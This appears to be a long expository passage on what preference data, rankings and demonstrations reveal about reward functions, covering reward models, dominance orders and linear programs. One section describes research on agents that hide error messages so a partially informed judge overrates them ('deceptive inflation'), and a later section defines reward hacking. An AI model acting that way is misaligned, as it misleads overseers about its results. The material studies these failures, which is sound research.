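For full trajectories, they prove only that some changes always go undetected: positive scaling, shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps. In some environments other changes go undetected too, such as moving b from 3 to 1 in the three-outcome case. They left open exactly which changes go undetected, and there still seems to be no general answer.

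In some environments, however, the list is complete. Suppose a person chooses among a, b and c at every step, forever, with γ = ½. Under the reward (4, 3, 0), taking b once and then c forever has a return of 3, and so does taking c, then a twice, then c forever (0 + 2 + 1). Under (4, 1, 0), the returns are 1 and 3, so the two no longer tie. Wherever b lies between c and a, taking b once and then c forever ties with some sequence of a's and c's, because the discounts ½, ¼, ⅛, … can add up to any number between 0 and 1. The ranking of trajectories therefore determines b's exact position between c and a, although the judge never reports how much better anything is.

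### Preferences over lotteries of trajectories

A noiseless judge can reveal the size of the gaps between rewards in a one-shot choice too, if the observer offers gambles. Suppose the judge finds b as good as a ¾ chance of a and a ¼ chance of c. Then the reward of b lies three quarters of the way from that of c to that of a, as it does when a, b and c have rewards (4, 3, 0).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory behind this method, proving that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, so the observer can set the utility of c to 0 and that of a to 1. The judge's point of indifference then determines the utility of b.

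Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem with trajectories as the prizes and returns as the utilities. A positive rescaling of returns corresponds to a rescaling of the reward, and a constant shift to shaping with a Φ that has the same value in every starting state. Only these changes and changes to unreachable steps therefore go undetected.

A policy is a lottery over trajectories, so these preferences include the policy order. The judge can also compare lotteries that no policy produces, such as a guaranteed winning ticket, and trajectories with different starting states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that shaping preserves the order of lotteries over trajectories if and only if the lotteries have the same distribution of starting states. In the two-state world, "always 1" originally has a return of 2 from either state, but after the shaping above it has a return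 of 2 from state 0 and −2 from state 1.

### Ranking trajectories and ranking policies

Neither the noiseless ranking of trajectories nor the policy order determines the other. Changing the rewards of two equally likely next states from (1, 1) to (2, 0) keeps the policy order, because the expected reward is still 1, but breaks a tie between two trajectories. Changing the rewards of trajectories a, b and c from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 1, 0) keeps their ranking, but b goes from better to worse than a coin flip between a and c, which has an expected reward of 2.

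The table lists whether each kind of data detects four changes of reward, assuming that the observer of noisy comparisons knows β.

| Data | (4, 3, 0) to (8, 6, 0) | (4, 3, 0) to (5, 4, 1) | (4, 3, 0) to (4, 1, 0) | Next-state rewards (1, 1) to (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
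| Ranking of fragments | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranking of full trajectories | No | No | No | Yes |
| Preferences over lotteries of trajectories | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking of policies | No | No | Yes | No |

Noiseless rankings can therefore provide too little information even to find an optimal policy, for example when the only options are b and the coin flip.

### Reward models for language models

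Developers of language models use comparisons to train a reward model, a network that assigns a score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. Judges usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The prompt acts as the starting state, so these judges never compare trajectories with different starting states, and the scores have a separate unknown constant for each prompt instead of one constant overall.

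Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, is the same for both responses, so its difference is zero and the data cannot determine its weight.

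The constants do no harm when a program picks the best response to a given prompt, or when somebody ranks policies, because a policy cannot choose its prompts. They do matter if earlier actions influence which state comes next. Rawat gives the example of an engine that its owner can keep or replace:

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Reward recovered from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
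| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards come from direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward gap between keeping and replacing the engine is correct at both mileages, 1.5 and 0.7. But the method shifts the low-mileage rewards by −0.76 and the high-mileage rewards by 0.10, so keeping a high-mileage engine seems better than keeping a low-mileage one. An owner who plans ahead needs the true reward levels, because replacing the engine today determines its mileage tomorrow.

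The constants also matter when developers use scores to select training data from many prompts at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses with the highest scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt but replaced 23 to 50% of the selected responses, and the average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33.

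So the models' constants contained useful information about which prompts had good responses. Comparison training does not explain this, because it does not determine the constants. The two models whose performance fell most after the subtraction had learned from pairwise preferences, so their constants presumably reflect how the networks generalise from one prompt to another. Another model's constants might not be as useful.

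Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to select better responses by adding ratings to the training data. The models learned to match both the average rating of each prompt's responses and the differences between the responses' ratings. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way selected responses with an average rating 0.12 higher than those selected by a model trained on the differences alone. The model trained on differences alone ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a test of only within-prompt ranking would have favoured the model that selected worse responses.

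### Reward models that also learn a variance

When judges split 55 to 45 between two responses, the responses may be almost equally good, or they may be very different and divide opinion. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. Some newer reward models therefore give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which measures how much its value varies between judges. The probability that judges prefer response 1 to response 2 is then

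N((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons cannot determine both the mean and the standard deviation functions of the reward. Adding a constant to all means, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper states this for one constant and one scale overall, but both can differ from prompt to prompt if judges compare only responses to the same prompt.

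With few responses, the ambiguity is even greater. Suppose judges prefer a to b with odds of 2:1, b to c with odds of 3:1 and a to c with odds of 6:1. The model fits these odds exactly by placing b 54% of the way from c to a if a's standard deviation is twice c's, or 69% of the way if c's is twice a's. The Bradley–Terry model gives 61%, because it assumes that all responses are equally noisy.

To remove the ambiguity, Fang and colleagues add two anchors. These are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, and a label records whether each response exceeds each threshold. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response exceeds them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal scale, so that N(z₁) = q₁ and N(z₂) = q₂. The model implies r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. These two equations have the solution

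s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, let the thresholds be 0 and 1. If 84% of judges put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If only 69% put it above the lower threshold and the upper figure stays at 50%, z₁ is about ½, so r is still 1 but s is 2. A single threshold would give only one probability, which cannot determine both r and s.

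In simulations, the method recovered both functions, and on four data sets with divided judges it outperformed the alternatives that Fang and colleagues tested. Anchors would also remove the separate constants for each prompt, provided that a threshold means the same thing for every prompt. That condition is hard to meet. Existing data sets often lack anchor labels, so the researchers produced them by applying two thresholds to the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. The learned reward then takes on the labeller's scale, and if the labeller is a reward model trained on comparisons, its scores also contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

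### Judges who see only part of a trajectory

All these results assume that the judge knows what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of what happened, such as a log of what a software agent did. In its model, the judge forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced each log and compares the average returns under those beliefs. The observer knows the beliefs and has unlimited comparisons.

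Suppose a judge cannot tell outcomes a and b apart and considers them equally likely, but can distinguish c from both. The judge's comparisons then determine only ½(r_a + r_b) − r_c. If the true reward (r_a, r_b, r_c) is (7, 0, 0), the reward (0, 7, 0) fits the comparisons equally well, and a program that optimises it always picks b and gets a true reward of 0, a loss that potential shaping never causes.

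In general, two return functions fit the same comparisons if and only if, apart from a constant, their difference lies in

ker B ∩ im Γ.

The matrix B contains the judge's beliefs, and its kernel, ker B, contains every change in returns that averages to zero under each belief. The matrix Γ turns rewards into returns, and its image, im Γ, contains every change in returns that some reward function can produce. A change stays hidden only if it is in both ker B and im Γ.

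The second condition can remove the ambiguity completely. Suppose that a trajectory has two steps, each with outcome a or b, and that the judge sees which outcomes occurred but not their order. A judge who finds both orders equally likely would not notice if the return of "a then b" rose and that of "b then a" fell by the same amount. But no change to the rewards for a and b can have only this effect, because the returns of "a twice" and "b twice" would have to stay the same, and those returns determine both rewards.

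Lang and colleagues give an example of each kind with an agent that installs software. In one, the agent can switch off error messages, and a successful installation produces the same log either way. The judge's choices determine only an average of the values of succeeding with and without error messages, so a reward that strongly favours hiding errors fits those choices perfectly. In the other, the agent can choose to produce a long log that the judge dislikes reading. A silent log could mean either that the installation succeeded or that the agent skipped it, but the judge's choices still determine all returns up to a constant.

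A program that ignores the judge's limited view learns how good trajectories look to the judge. Lang and colleagues study the case where what happened fully determines what the judge sees. They prove that a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return then has at least one of two faults, compared with a policy that maximizes true return but not apparent return. It makes the judge overestimate its results more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it gives up some true return to make the judge underestimate its results less, which they call overjustification.

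In four small simulations with an artificial judge, a program that took the judge's beliefs into account found the best policy in three cases where an ordinary program did not. In the fourth, both programs hid the errors, because the comparisons did not rule out a reward for hiding them. The reward was also ambiguous in one of the other three cases, so the program's success there was luck.

The observer rarely knows the judge's beliefs exactly. If the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the bound on these return errors is loose when the judge can barely distinguish some trajectories.

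Nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible history of a complex system, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a judge's belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. The return is a weighted sum of the true feature strengths, and the judge's feedback applies the same weights to the believed strengths. In an early experiment they cite, judges watched a video of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. An observer who knows what the judges believed can attribute the reward to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

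The weights remain ambiguous if the judge's beliefs do not vary enough. Suppose a judge cares about whether a proof is correct and whether it is well written, but cannot check hard proofs and assumes that the well-written ones are correct. The two features always appear together in the judge's beliefs, so the feedback determines only the sum of their weights. If the judge also sees an easy proof that is correct but badly written, the feedback determines each weight. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge sometimes believes are present.

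Lang and Forré also show that the observer can use a richer list of features in place of the judge's exact list. The richer list must be able to represent every return and every judgement that the judge's list allows, and the ambiguity must be zero for the richer list too. They suggest building such lists from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that cannot see the state and estimates it with an imperfect model of the environment. Each step's reward is an average over the states possible under that estimate, so errors in the model distort the features of the trajectories that judges compare, and therefore the learned reward.

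## The ranking of policies on which all feasible rewards agree

Most methods pick one reward from the feasible set. An observer can instead keep the whole set and look for comparisons between policies that hold under every reward in it. These comparisons make up the dominance order. Policy π dominates policy π′ if J(π) ≥ J(π′) under every feasible reward. Two policies are incomparable if one feasible reward puts π strictly above π′ and another puts π′ strictly above π.

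Suppose a person chose a from the menu of a, b and c, and we want to compare the lotteries X = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and Y = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Under the reward (4, 3, 0), X has an expected return of 3.6 and Y has 2.3. Under (4, 0, 3), X has 2.4 and Y has 3.2. Both rewards are feasible, so X and Y are incomparable.

### A test for dominance

Expected return is a dot product, J(π) = η · R, so π dominates π′ exactly when

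(η − η′) · R ≥ 0 for every feasible R.

Whether π dominates π′ depends only on the difference η − η′ between their occupancy measures. The dual cone of a set consists of the vectors whose dot product with every member of the set is at least zero, so π dominates π′ exactly when η − η′ lies in the dual cone of the feasible set.

For the person who chose a, we can work out the dual cone by hand. The entries of d = X − Y add up to zero, because both lotteries add up to 1. Substituting d_a = −d_b − d_c gives

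d · r = −d_b(r_a − r_b) − d_c(r_a − r_c).

We know only that neither of the two gaps in brackets is negative, so the sum is sure to be at least zero only if d_b ≤ 0 and d_c ≤ 0. One lottery dominates another when it gives neither b nor c more often than the other does. X gives b more often than Y, and Y gives c more often than X, so neither dominates.

Dominance is transitive, because the sum of two vectors in a cone is also in the cone. Mixing two policies with the same third policy in the same proportion preserves any dominance between them, because it shrinks their difference without changing its direction.

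### What a list of preferences implies

When the evidence is a list of preferences, each entry "P is at least as good as Q" supplies a vector g = P − Q and a condition g · R ≥ 0. Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, identifies every other comparison that the list implies. If the list supplies the vectors g₁, …, g_k, then d · R ≥ 0 for every feasible R exactly when

d = λ₁g₁ + … + λ_k g_k for some weights λᵢ ≥ 0.

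Such weights are sufficient because they make d · R a sum of non-negative terms. They are also necessary. Suppose d is not such a combination. The combinations form a closed convex cone, so some hyperplane through the origin separates d from it. The vector perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing to the cone's side, is a reward R with gᵢ · R ≥ 0 for every entry on the list and d · R < 0. This reward fits all the evidence and ranks the two policies the other way. The answer therefore always has a short proof, either a set of weights or a counterexample.

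The choice of a supplies (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). The only way to build X − Y from them is

(0.1, 0.3, −0.4) = −0.3(1, −1, 0) + 0.4(1, 0, −1),

which has a negative weight. Now suppose we learn that the person also prefers b to c. This adds (0, 1, −1) to the list, and

(0.1, 0.3, −0.4) = 0.1(1, −1, 0) + 0.4(0, 1, −1).

X now dominates Y. The weights show how to turn Y into X in two steps. Moving a probability of 0.4 from c to b gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and then moving 0.1 from b to a gives X. Each step is an improvement under every feasible reward.

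Preferences between trajectories work in the same way, with g as the difference between the two trajectories' discounted counts of each transition. We then have to split the policies' occupancy measures by next state, so that they are also defined over transitions.

The lemma also identifies lists that no informative reward can satisfy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a partial ordering of policies as one way for a designer to specify a task, and they prove that some environments have orderings that no reward function over states, actions and next states can produce. In the two-state world, for example, no reward puts both "stay" and "swap" above both "always 0" and "always 1". That ordering would require four differences in return to be positive. But if the two that involve "stay" get weight ¾ and the two that involve "swap" get weight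 ¼, the weighted sum is zero under every reward, so the four cannot all be positive.

Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. An observer doesn't face the risk that a suitable reward may be missing, because the dominance order comes from a set of rewards.

### One optimal demonstrator

When the evidence is the behaviour of an optimal agent, the feasible set is the normal cone at the agent's occupancy measure η_E. Standard convex duality then gives a simple rule for dominance.

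The rule comes from the tangent cone, the set of directions in which we can move a small distance from η_E without leaving the polytope of occupancy measures. A reward R makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when no such move raises the expected return, that is, when v · R ≤ 0 for every tangent direction v. We need the converse: which vectors v satisfy v · R ≤ 0 for every feasible R? A closed convex cone is the dual of its own dual, a theorem that Leonetti (2022) uses in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, and the tangent cone of a polytope is closed. So the answer is exactly the tangent directions. Applied to v = η′ − η, this means that π dominates π′ exactly when

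η_E + t(η′ − η) is an occupancy measure for some small t > 0.

An occupancy measure has to satisfy the flow equations and have no negative entries. The flow equations hold automatically, since η and η′ both satisfy them and their difference adds nothing to either side. The entries where η_E is positive stay positive if t is small enough. That leaves the entries where η_E is zero, and there we need η′(s, a) − η(s, a) ≥ 0. Therefore π dominates π′ exactly when

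η(s, a) ≤ η′(s, a) for every state–action pair that the demonstrator never uses.

We can check this using Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's description of the normal cone, in which every feasible reward is potential shaping minus a penalty δ(s, a) ≥ 0 on each unused pair. Shaping changes all returns equally, so J(π) − J(π′) is the sum of δ(s, a)(η′(s, a) − η(s, a)) over the unused pairs. The penalties can take any non-negative values, so J(π) ≥ J(π′) under every feasible reward only if η′(s, a) ≥ η(s, a) for every unused pair.

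Unused pairs include every action in states the demonstrator never enters. The ranking does not depend on how a policy divides its time among the pairs the demonstrator uses.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world always takes action 1. The unused state-action pairs are action 0 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1.

| Policy | Use of action 0 in state 0 | Use of action 0 in state 1 | Deterministic policies it dominates |
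|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | All the others |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | Always 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 1 | None |
| Always 0 | 1½ | ½ | None |

"Swap" is incomparable with both "stay" and "always 0", because it uses one of the unused pairs more and the other less. A policy that picks either action at random in each state uses each unused pair with frequency ½, so it dominates "always 0" and is incomparable with "stay" and "swap".

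Suppose a program copies the demonstrator on some runs and follows another policy π′ on the rest. It uses every unused pair no more than π′ does, so it dominates π′, and copying the demonstrator on more runs never makes it worse. Programs whose only fault is that they sometimes take the same wrong action in the same state can all be ranked against each other, and those that take it less often rank higher.

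The number of inequalities to satisfy depends on the model of behaviour. With 10 states, 4 actions in each, and a demonstrator who visits every state and always takes the same action there, an observer who assumes only that the demonstrator is optimal has 30 inequalities, one for each unused state-action pair. If the demonstrator is instead Boltzmann-rational, with a precision that may differ between states, the observer knows the shortfalls within each state up to a scale. Then π dominates π′ if it loses no more than π′ in each state, which gives 10 inequalities. If the precision is the same in every state, even if unknown, only one inequality remains and the order is complete.

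### How much each answer adds

We can measure how complete the order is by the probability that, when two lotteries over a, b and c are drawn independently and uniformly at random, one dominates the other.

| What the observer knows | Position of b on the scale from c (0) to a (1) | Share of pairs that are comparable |
|---|---|---|
| The person chose a | At most 1, and possibly below c | 1/3 |
| Also, b beats c | Between 0 and 1 | 2/3 |
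| Also, b beats an even gamble on a and c | Between ½ and 1 | 5/6 |
| The exact value of b | One number | 1 |

The first two shares follow from symmetry. The three differences between the lotteries' probabilities sum to zero, so one has the opposite sign to the other two, and it is equally likely to be the difference for a, b or c. If we know only that the person chose a, the lotteries are comparable only when a's difference is the odd one out, because one lottery then gives both b and c less often than the other does. If we also know that the person prefers b to c, the lotteries are incomparable only when b's difference is the odd one out.

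In those remaining pairs, one lottery gives b more often and both a and c less often. Suppose its probability of b is higher by 0.3, and its probabilities of a and c are lower by 0.2 and 0.1. It is the better lottery if the value of b is more than two thirds of the way from that of c to that of a, and the worse one if the value of b is lower than that. Every such pair has a break-even point, which for random lotteries is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The pair is incomparable if this point lies inside the range still possible for b. If that range has width w, the share of all pairs that are incomparable is w/3. Asking about the even gamble cuts the width from 1 to ½, and each further question that halves the range also halves the number of incomparable pairs.

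Which preferences are known matters as well as how many. Knowing only that b is preferred to c makes almost no pairs of lotteries comparable, because one lottery then dominates another only if both give a with the same probability. Knowing that a is preferred to both b and c makes a third of pairs comparable, while knowing that a is preferred to b and b to c makes two thirds comparable.

### Ties, mixtures and narrower reward classes

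One policy strictly dominates another if it dominates it and scores strictly higher under at least one feasible reward. If it had to score strictly higher under every feasible reward, no policy would strictly dominate another, because the zero reward fits any optimal demonstrator and makes all policies equal. For the person who chose a, getting a for certain strictly dominates getting b for certain, although the feasible reward (4, 4, 0) ties them. Dominance is stronger if π uses every unused pair strictly less than π′ does, because the only feasible rewards that tie them are then the degenerate ones that make all policies equal.

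Degenerate rewards do not change the order, though they are a serious problem for a program that optimises a single inferred reward. The zero reward satisfies d · R ≥ 0 for every d, so removing it from the set adds no comparisons. Removing (4, 4, 0) and every other reward with a hidden tie adds none either, because each is a limit of feasible rewards without ties, such as (4, 3.99, 0). McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) prove more generally, in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, that in finitely many dimensions any order that comes from a set of utility functions also comes from a set in which every function respects all the strict comparisons.

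Adding weighted averages of feasible rewards to the feasible set doesn't change the order, because if π does at least as well as π′ under R₁ and under R₂, it does at least as well under any weighted average of them. An observer who knows that the person has either the reward (4, 3, 0) or the reward (4, 1, 0) therefore gets the same order as one who knows only that b lies somewhere between ¼ and ¾ of the way from c to a. Leonetti proves, as do McCarthy and colleagues, that two sets of utility functions give the same order exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone once constants are added. In an MDP, shaping and redistribution take the place of the constants.

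One drawback of this order is that it ignores how likely each reward is, so a reward with a probability of 1% counts as much as one with 99%. The order can also leave few policies comparable. If two judges always disagree and nobody knows which is reliable, the set can contain both a reward and its exact reversal, and two policies are then comparable only if they tie under that reward.

Evidence that shrinks the feasible set can add comparisons but cannot remove them, and the same is true of assumptions about which rewards are possible. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's framework, restricting rewards to a class keeps only the feasible rewards that belong to that class. In the two-state world, an observer who sees "always 1" cannot compare two of the six pairs of deterministic policies. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state makes the order complete, with "stay" and "swap" tied.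 If the assumption is false, the added comparisons may be false too. For example, an agent that dislikes moving would not rank "stay" and "swap" equally.

Shrinking the feasible set does not always add comparisons to the ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* only bounds how suboptimal each demonstrator can be, so its feasible set always contains the constant rewards. If all the bounds are positive, the set also contains every reward close enough to a constant one. So for any two policies with different occupancy measures, the first has a higher return under some feasible reward and the second has a higher return under another. The dominance order then contains only exact ties, however many demonstrators the observer adds.

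The constraints so far set no lower limit on the size of the rewards. In the earlier example, an optimal person always takes a, and another person always takes b at a loss of at most 0.2. The second person adds nothing to the order, because any reward that fits the first person's behaviour can be scaled down until the loss is below 0.2. But if we also know that a is better than c by at least 1, then b must lie at least 80% of the way from c to a, and the share of comparable lotteries rises from 1/3 to 14/15.

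### When the order is complete

If all feasible rewards have the same policy order, the dominance order is that policy order. This remains true if some feasible rewards instead make all policies equal. Skalse and colleagues showed in their 2022 paper on reward hacking that any other difference in policy order leads to a contradiction, with two rewards ranking some pair of policies in opposite ways. The feasible rewards therefore can't differ only in that some tie policies that others rank, unless those rewards tie all policies.

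Reward hacking happens when a program improves its score on a proxy reward but does worse on the true one. The paper calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its theorem is that two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them ranks all policies equally. An earlier section derived this from the geometry of occupancy measures.

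The paper also has a shorter argument for agents that may pick a policy at random and stick to it. If two rewards never contradict each other and neither makes all policies equal, some policy is best under both. Otherwise the rewards would rank a best policy for one and a best policy for the other in opposite orders. Likewise, some policy is worst under both. Each other policy ties with one mixture of these two policies under the first reward and with one under the second. If the two mixtures differed, any mixture between them would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. So each policy ties with the same mixture under both rewards, which means the rewards rank all policies alike.

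The rewards (4, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 0) fail this condition, because b is worth the same as a ¾ chance of a under the first and a ¼ chance of a under the second.

Considering only good policies does not help either. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. In the three-outcome case, compare a 1% chance of b with a ½% chance of c, where the person gets a the rest of the time. Under (4, 3, 0), the chance of b lowers the expected reward by 0.01 and the chance of c lowers it by 0.02. Under (4, 1, 0), the reductions are 0.03 and 0.02. Both lotteries are nearly optimal under both rewards, but the chance of b is better under the first reward and worse under the second.

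The theorem fails for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite list with at least two different occupancy measures, there is another reward that ranks the list differently without putting any two policies in the opposite order. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two of the eight possible cleaning plans. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. The reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom can also reverse the owner's ranking if the robot can randomise. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and cleaning the attic half the time is worth ½, but this reward gives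 them 0 and ½.

So whether the ranking is complete depends on which policies we want to compare. If we know that a person prefers a to b and b to c, we can rank the three outcomes completely, but infinitely many rankings of policies fit what we know.

### Incomplete preferences in economics

Economists studied orders of this kind long before anyone derived them from demonstrations. The standard theory of expected utility assumes completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about this assumption. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without it.

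According to McCarthy and colleagues, Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher value than another whenever the person strictly prefers the first. For the person who chose a, the reward (0, −1, −1) is such a function, since it penalises every use of an unused outcome. But it gives X a value of −0.4 and Y −0.5, so it ranks a pair that the evidence leaves incomparable. Any single function compares every pair of lotteries, so it can respect an incomplete order but cannot fully describe it. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the theorems as stated and showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the order. A finite list of preferences between lotteries defines an order of this kind, as does a demonstrator in a finite MDP.

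Sets of utility functions do describe incomplete orders. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked out when a set exists. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for finitely many outcomes. A relation over lotteries has the form

p is at least as good as q exactly when p · u ≥ q · u for every u in some set U

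if and only if it meets four conditions. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, preferences are transitive, mixing both lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change their ranking, and preferences don't jump when probabilities change slightly. Completeness is then the special case in which U needs only one member.

The theorem starts from an order and produces a set of rewards, the reverse of the dual-cone test. Because occupancy measures form a convex set, the theorem also applies to policies, so any ranking of behaviour in a finite MDP that meets the four conditions is the dominance order of some set of rewards. Leonetti found that, for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from an infinite set, the equivalence holds if that set is countable and fails if it is not.

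The mathematics is the same in both fields, but the gaps in the order can mean different things. Danan and colleagues distinguish people who cannot rank two options from people who have a complete ranking that an outsider has only partly identified. Leonetti describes a person who is unsure of their own future tastes. In reward learning, the feasible set normally represents the outsider's ignorance, so one more question may well close a gap, as it did for X and Y. If the person is truly undecided between two options, they will still give an answer when asked to choose, but it would be wrong to model that answer as a preference.

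Danan and colleagues also extend a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a society ranks lotteries by expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights, plus a constant. With feasible rewards in place of the members, anyone who fills the gaps in the dominance order with a single reward, while respecting every comparison already in it, must use a weighted sum of feasible rewards or a limit of such sums. For an optimal demonstrator, that reward is itself feasible. Completing the order this way therefore always means choosing one reward from the set, and wherever the order had a gap between two policies, some other reward in the set ranks them differently.

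### Whether the order is too sparse to use

A critic may still object that an order with so many gaps is of little use. The figures for three outcomes look encouraging only because there are so few. Here is the share of random pairs of lotteries that are comparable when there are more outcomes.

| Number of outcomes | The observer knows only the best one | The observer knows the full ranking of outcomes |
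|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/24,310 | 1/5 |

With n outcomes, the share of random lottery pairs that all feasible rewards rank the same way is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n − 1 things from 2n − 2 if the observer knows only the best outcome, and 2/n if they know the full ranking. To see why it is 2/n, note that drawing a lottery uniformly at random amounts to cutting a stick at n − 1 random points, with the pieces ordered from best outcome to worst. One lottery dominates another when each of its cuts lies at least as far along as the matching cut of the other. This holds for a given lottery in one in n of the equally likely ways the two sets of cuts can interleave, and either lottery can be the dominant one.

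A single optimal demonstrator ranks hardly any pairs of arbitrary policies in most environments, because most have many more than 10 state–action pairs. But people usually want to know whether a policy that resembles the demonstrator's is better than some alternative, and the order ranks many more of these pairs. Suppose there are n outcomes and the observer knows only that none is better than a. A lottery that gives a with probability p then dominates a share pⁿ⁻¹ of all lotteries. If p is 90%, that share is 81% with three outcomes and 39% with ten.

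The order is much less useful for choosing between two good imitators. If both pick a 90% of the time but differ in what they pick otherwise, they are always incomparable, because the one that makes some mistake less often must make another more often. To choose between them, we need evidence about which mistakes are worse.

Some of the gaps are also unimportant. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a conflict is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an optimiser is unlikely to come across. They suggest ignoring conflicts in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance, or counting how many pairs the proxy puts in the wrong order.

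Allowing a tolerance reduces the share of incomparable pairs in the three-outcome case. If b lies between ½ and 1 on the scale from c to a, a sixth of all pairs are incomparable. This share falls to 6.8% if we count a pair as comparable whenever one lottery can never be worse than the other by more than 5% of the gap between a and c. With a tolerance of 10%, it falls to 2.2%.

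## Computing the agreed ranking and choosing when it is silent

To treat two policies as comparable within a tolerance, an observer has to know how much worse one could be than the other. With three outcomes we can work this out by hand. In a larger MDP the observer can solve two linear programs, which minimise or maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. One finds the smallest difference in expected return over the feasible set, and the other the largest.

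### The smallest and the largest difference

Let η and η′ be the occupancy measures of policies π and π′. The programs compute

m = min (η − η′) · R and M = max (η − η′) · R, over all feasible R.

If m ≥ 0, π dominates π′. This is the dual-cone test in a form a solver can handle. If M ≤ 0, π′ dominates π. If m < 0 < M, the policies are incomparable, and the solver also returns two rewards that rank them in opposite orders, so anyone can check the result.

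Many feasible sets contain every positive multiple of their members, so m and M would be either zero or infinite without a cap on the rewards. If all runs have the same length, we can limit each reward to between 0 and 1, because shifting and shrinking a reward to fit doesn't change how it ranks policies. The cap affects the size of m and M but not their signs. If the evidence includes a bound in units of reward, such as a loss of at most 0.2, the cap has to use the same units.

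Suppose a person chose a, and we compare the lotteries X = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and Y = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) again. The expected reward of X minus that of Y is 0.1r_a + 0.3r_b − 0.4r_c. It is smallest at the reward (1, 0, 1), where it equals −0.3, and largest at (1, 1, 0), where it equals 0.4. If we learn that the person also prefers b to c, the smallest value rises to 0, and X dominates Y.

In an MDP, the programs use the linear-programming form of the feasible set, whose unknowns are the rewards and a value v(s) for each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that having several imperfect demonstrators adds no unknowns, because they all share the same v. Each demonstrator adds one inequality, as does each preference between two policies or trajectories.

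For the two-state world with a demonstrator who always takes action 1, the programs give these results for the three pairs that don't include the demonstrator's own policy:

| Pair | Smallest difference | Largest difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" minus "always 0" | 0 | 1 | "Stay" dominates |
| "Stay" minus "swap" | −1 | 1½ | Incomparable |
| "Swap" minus "always 0" | −¾ | 1½ | Incomparable |

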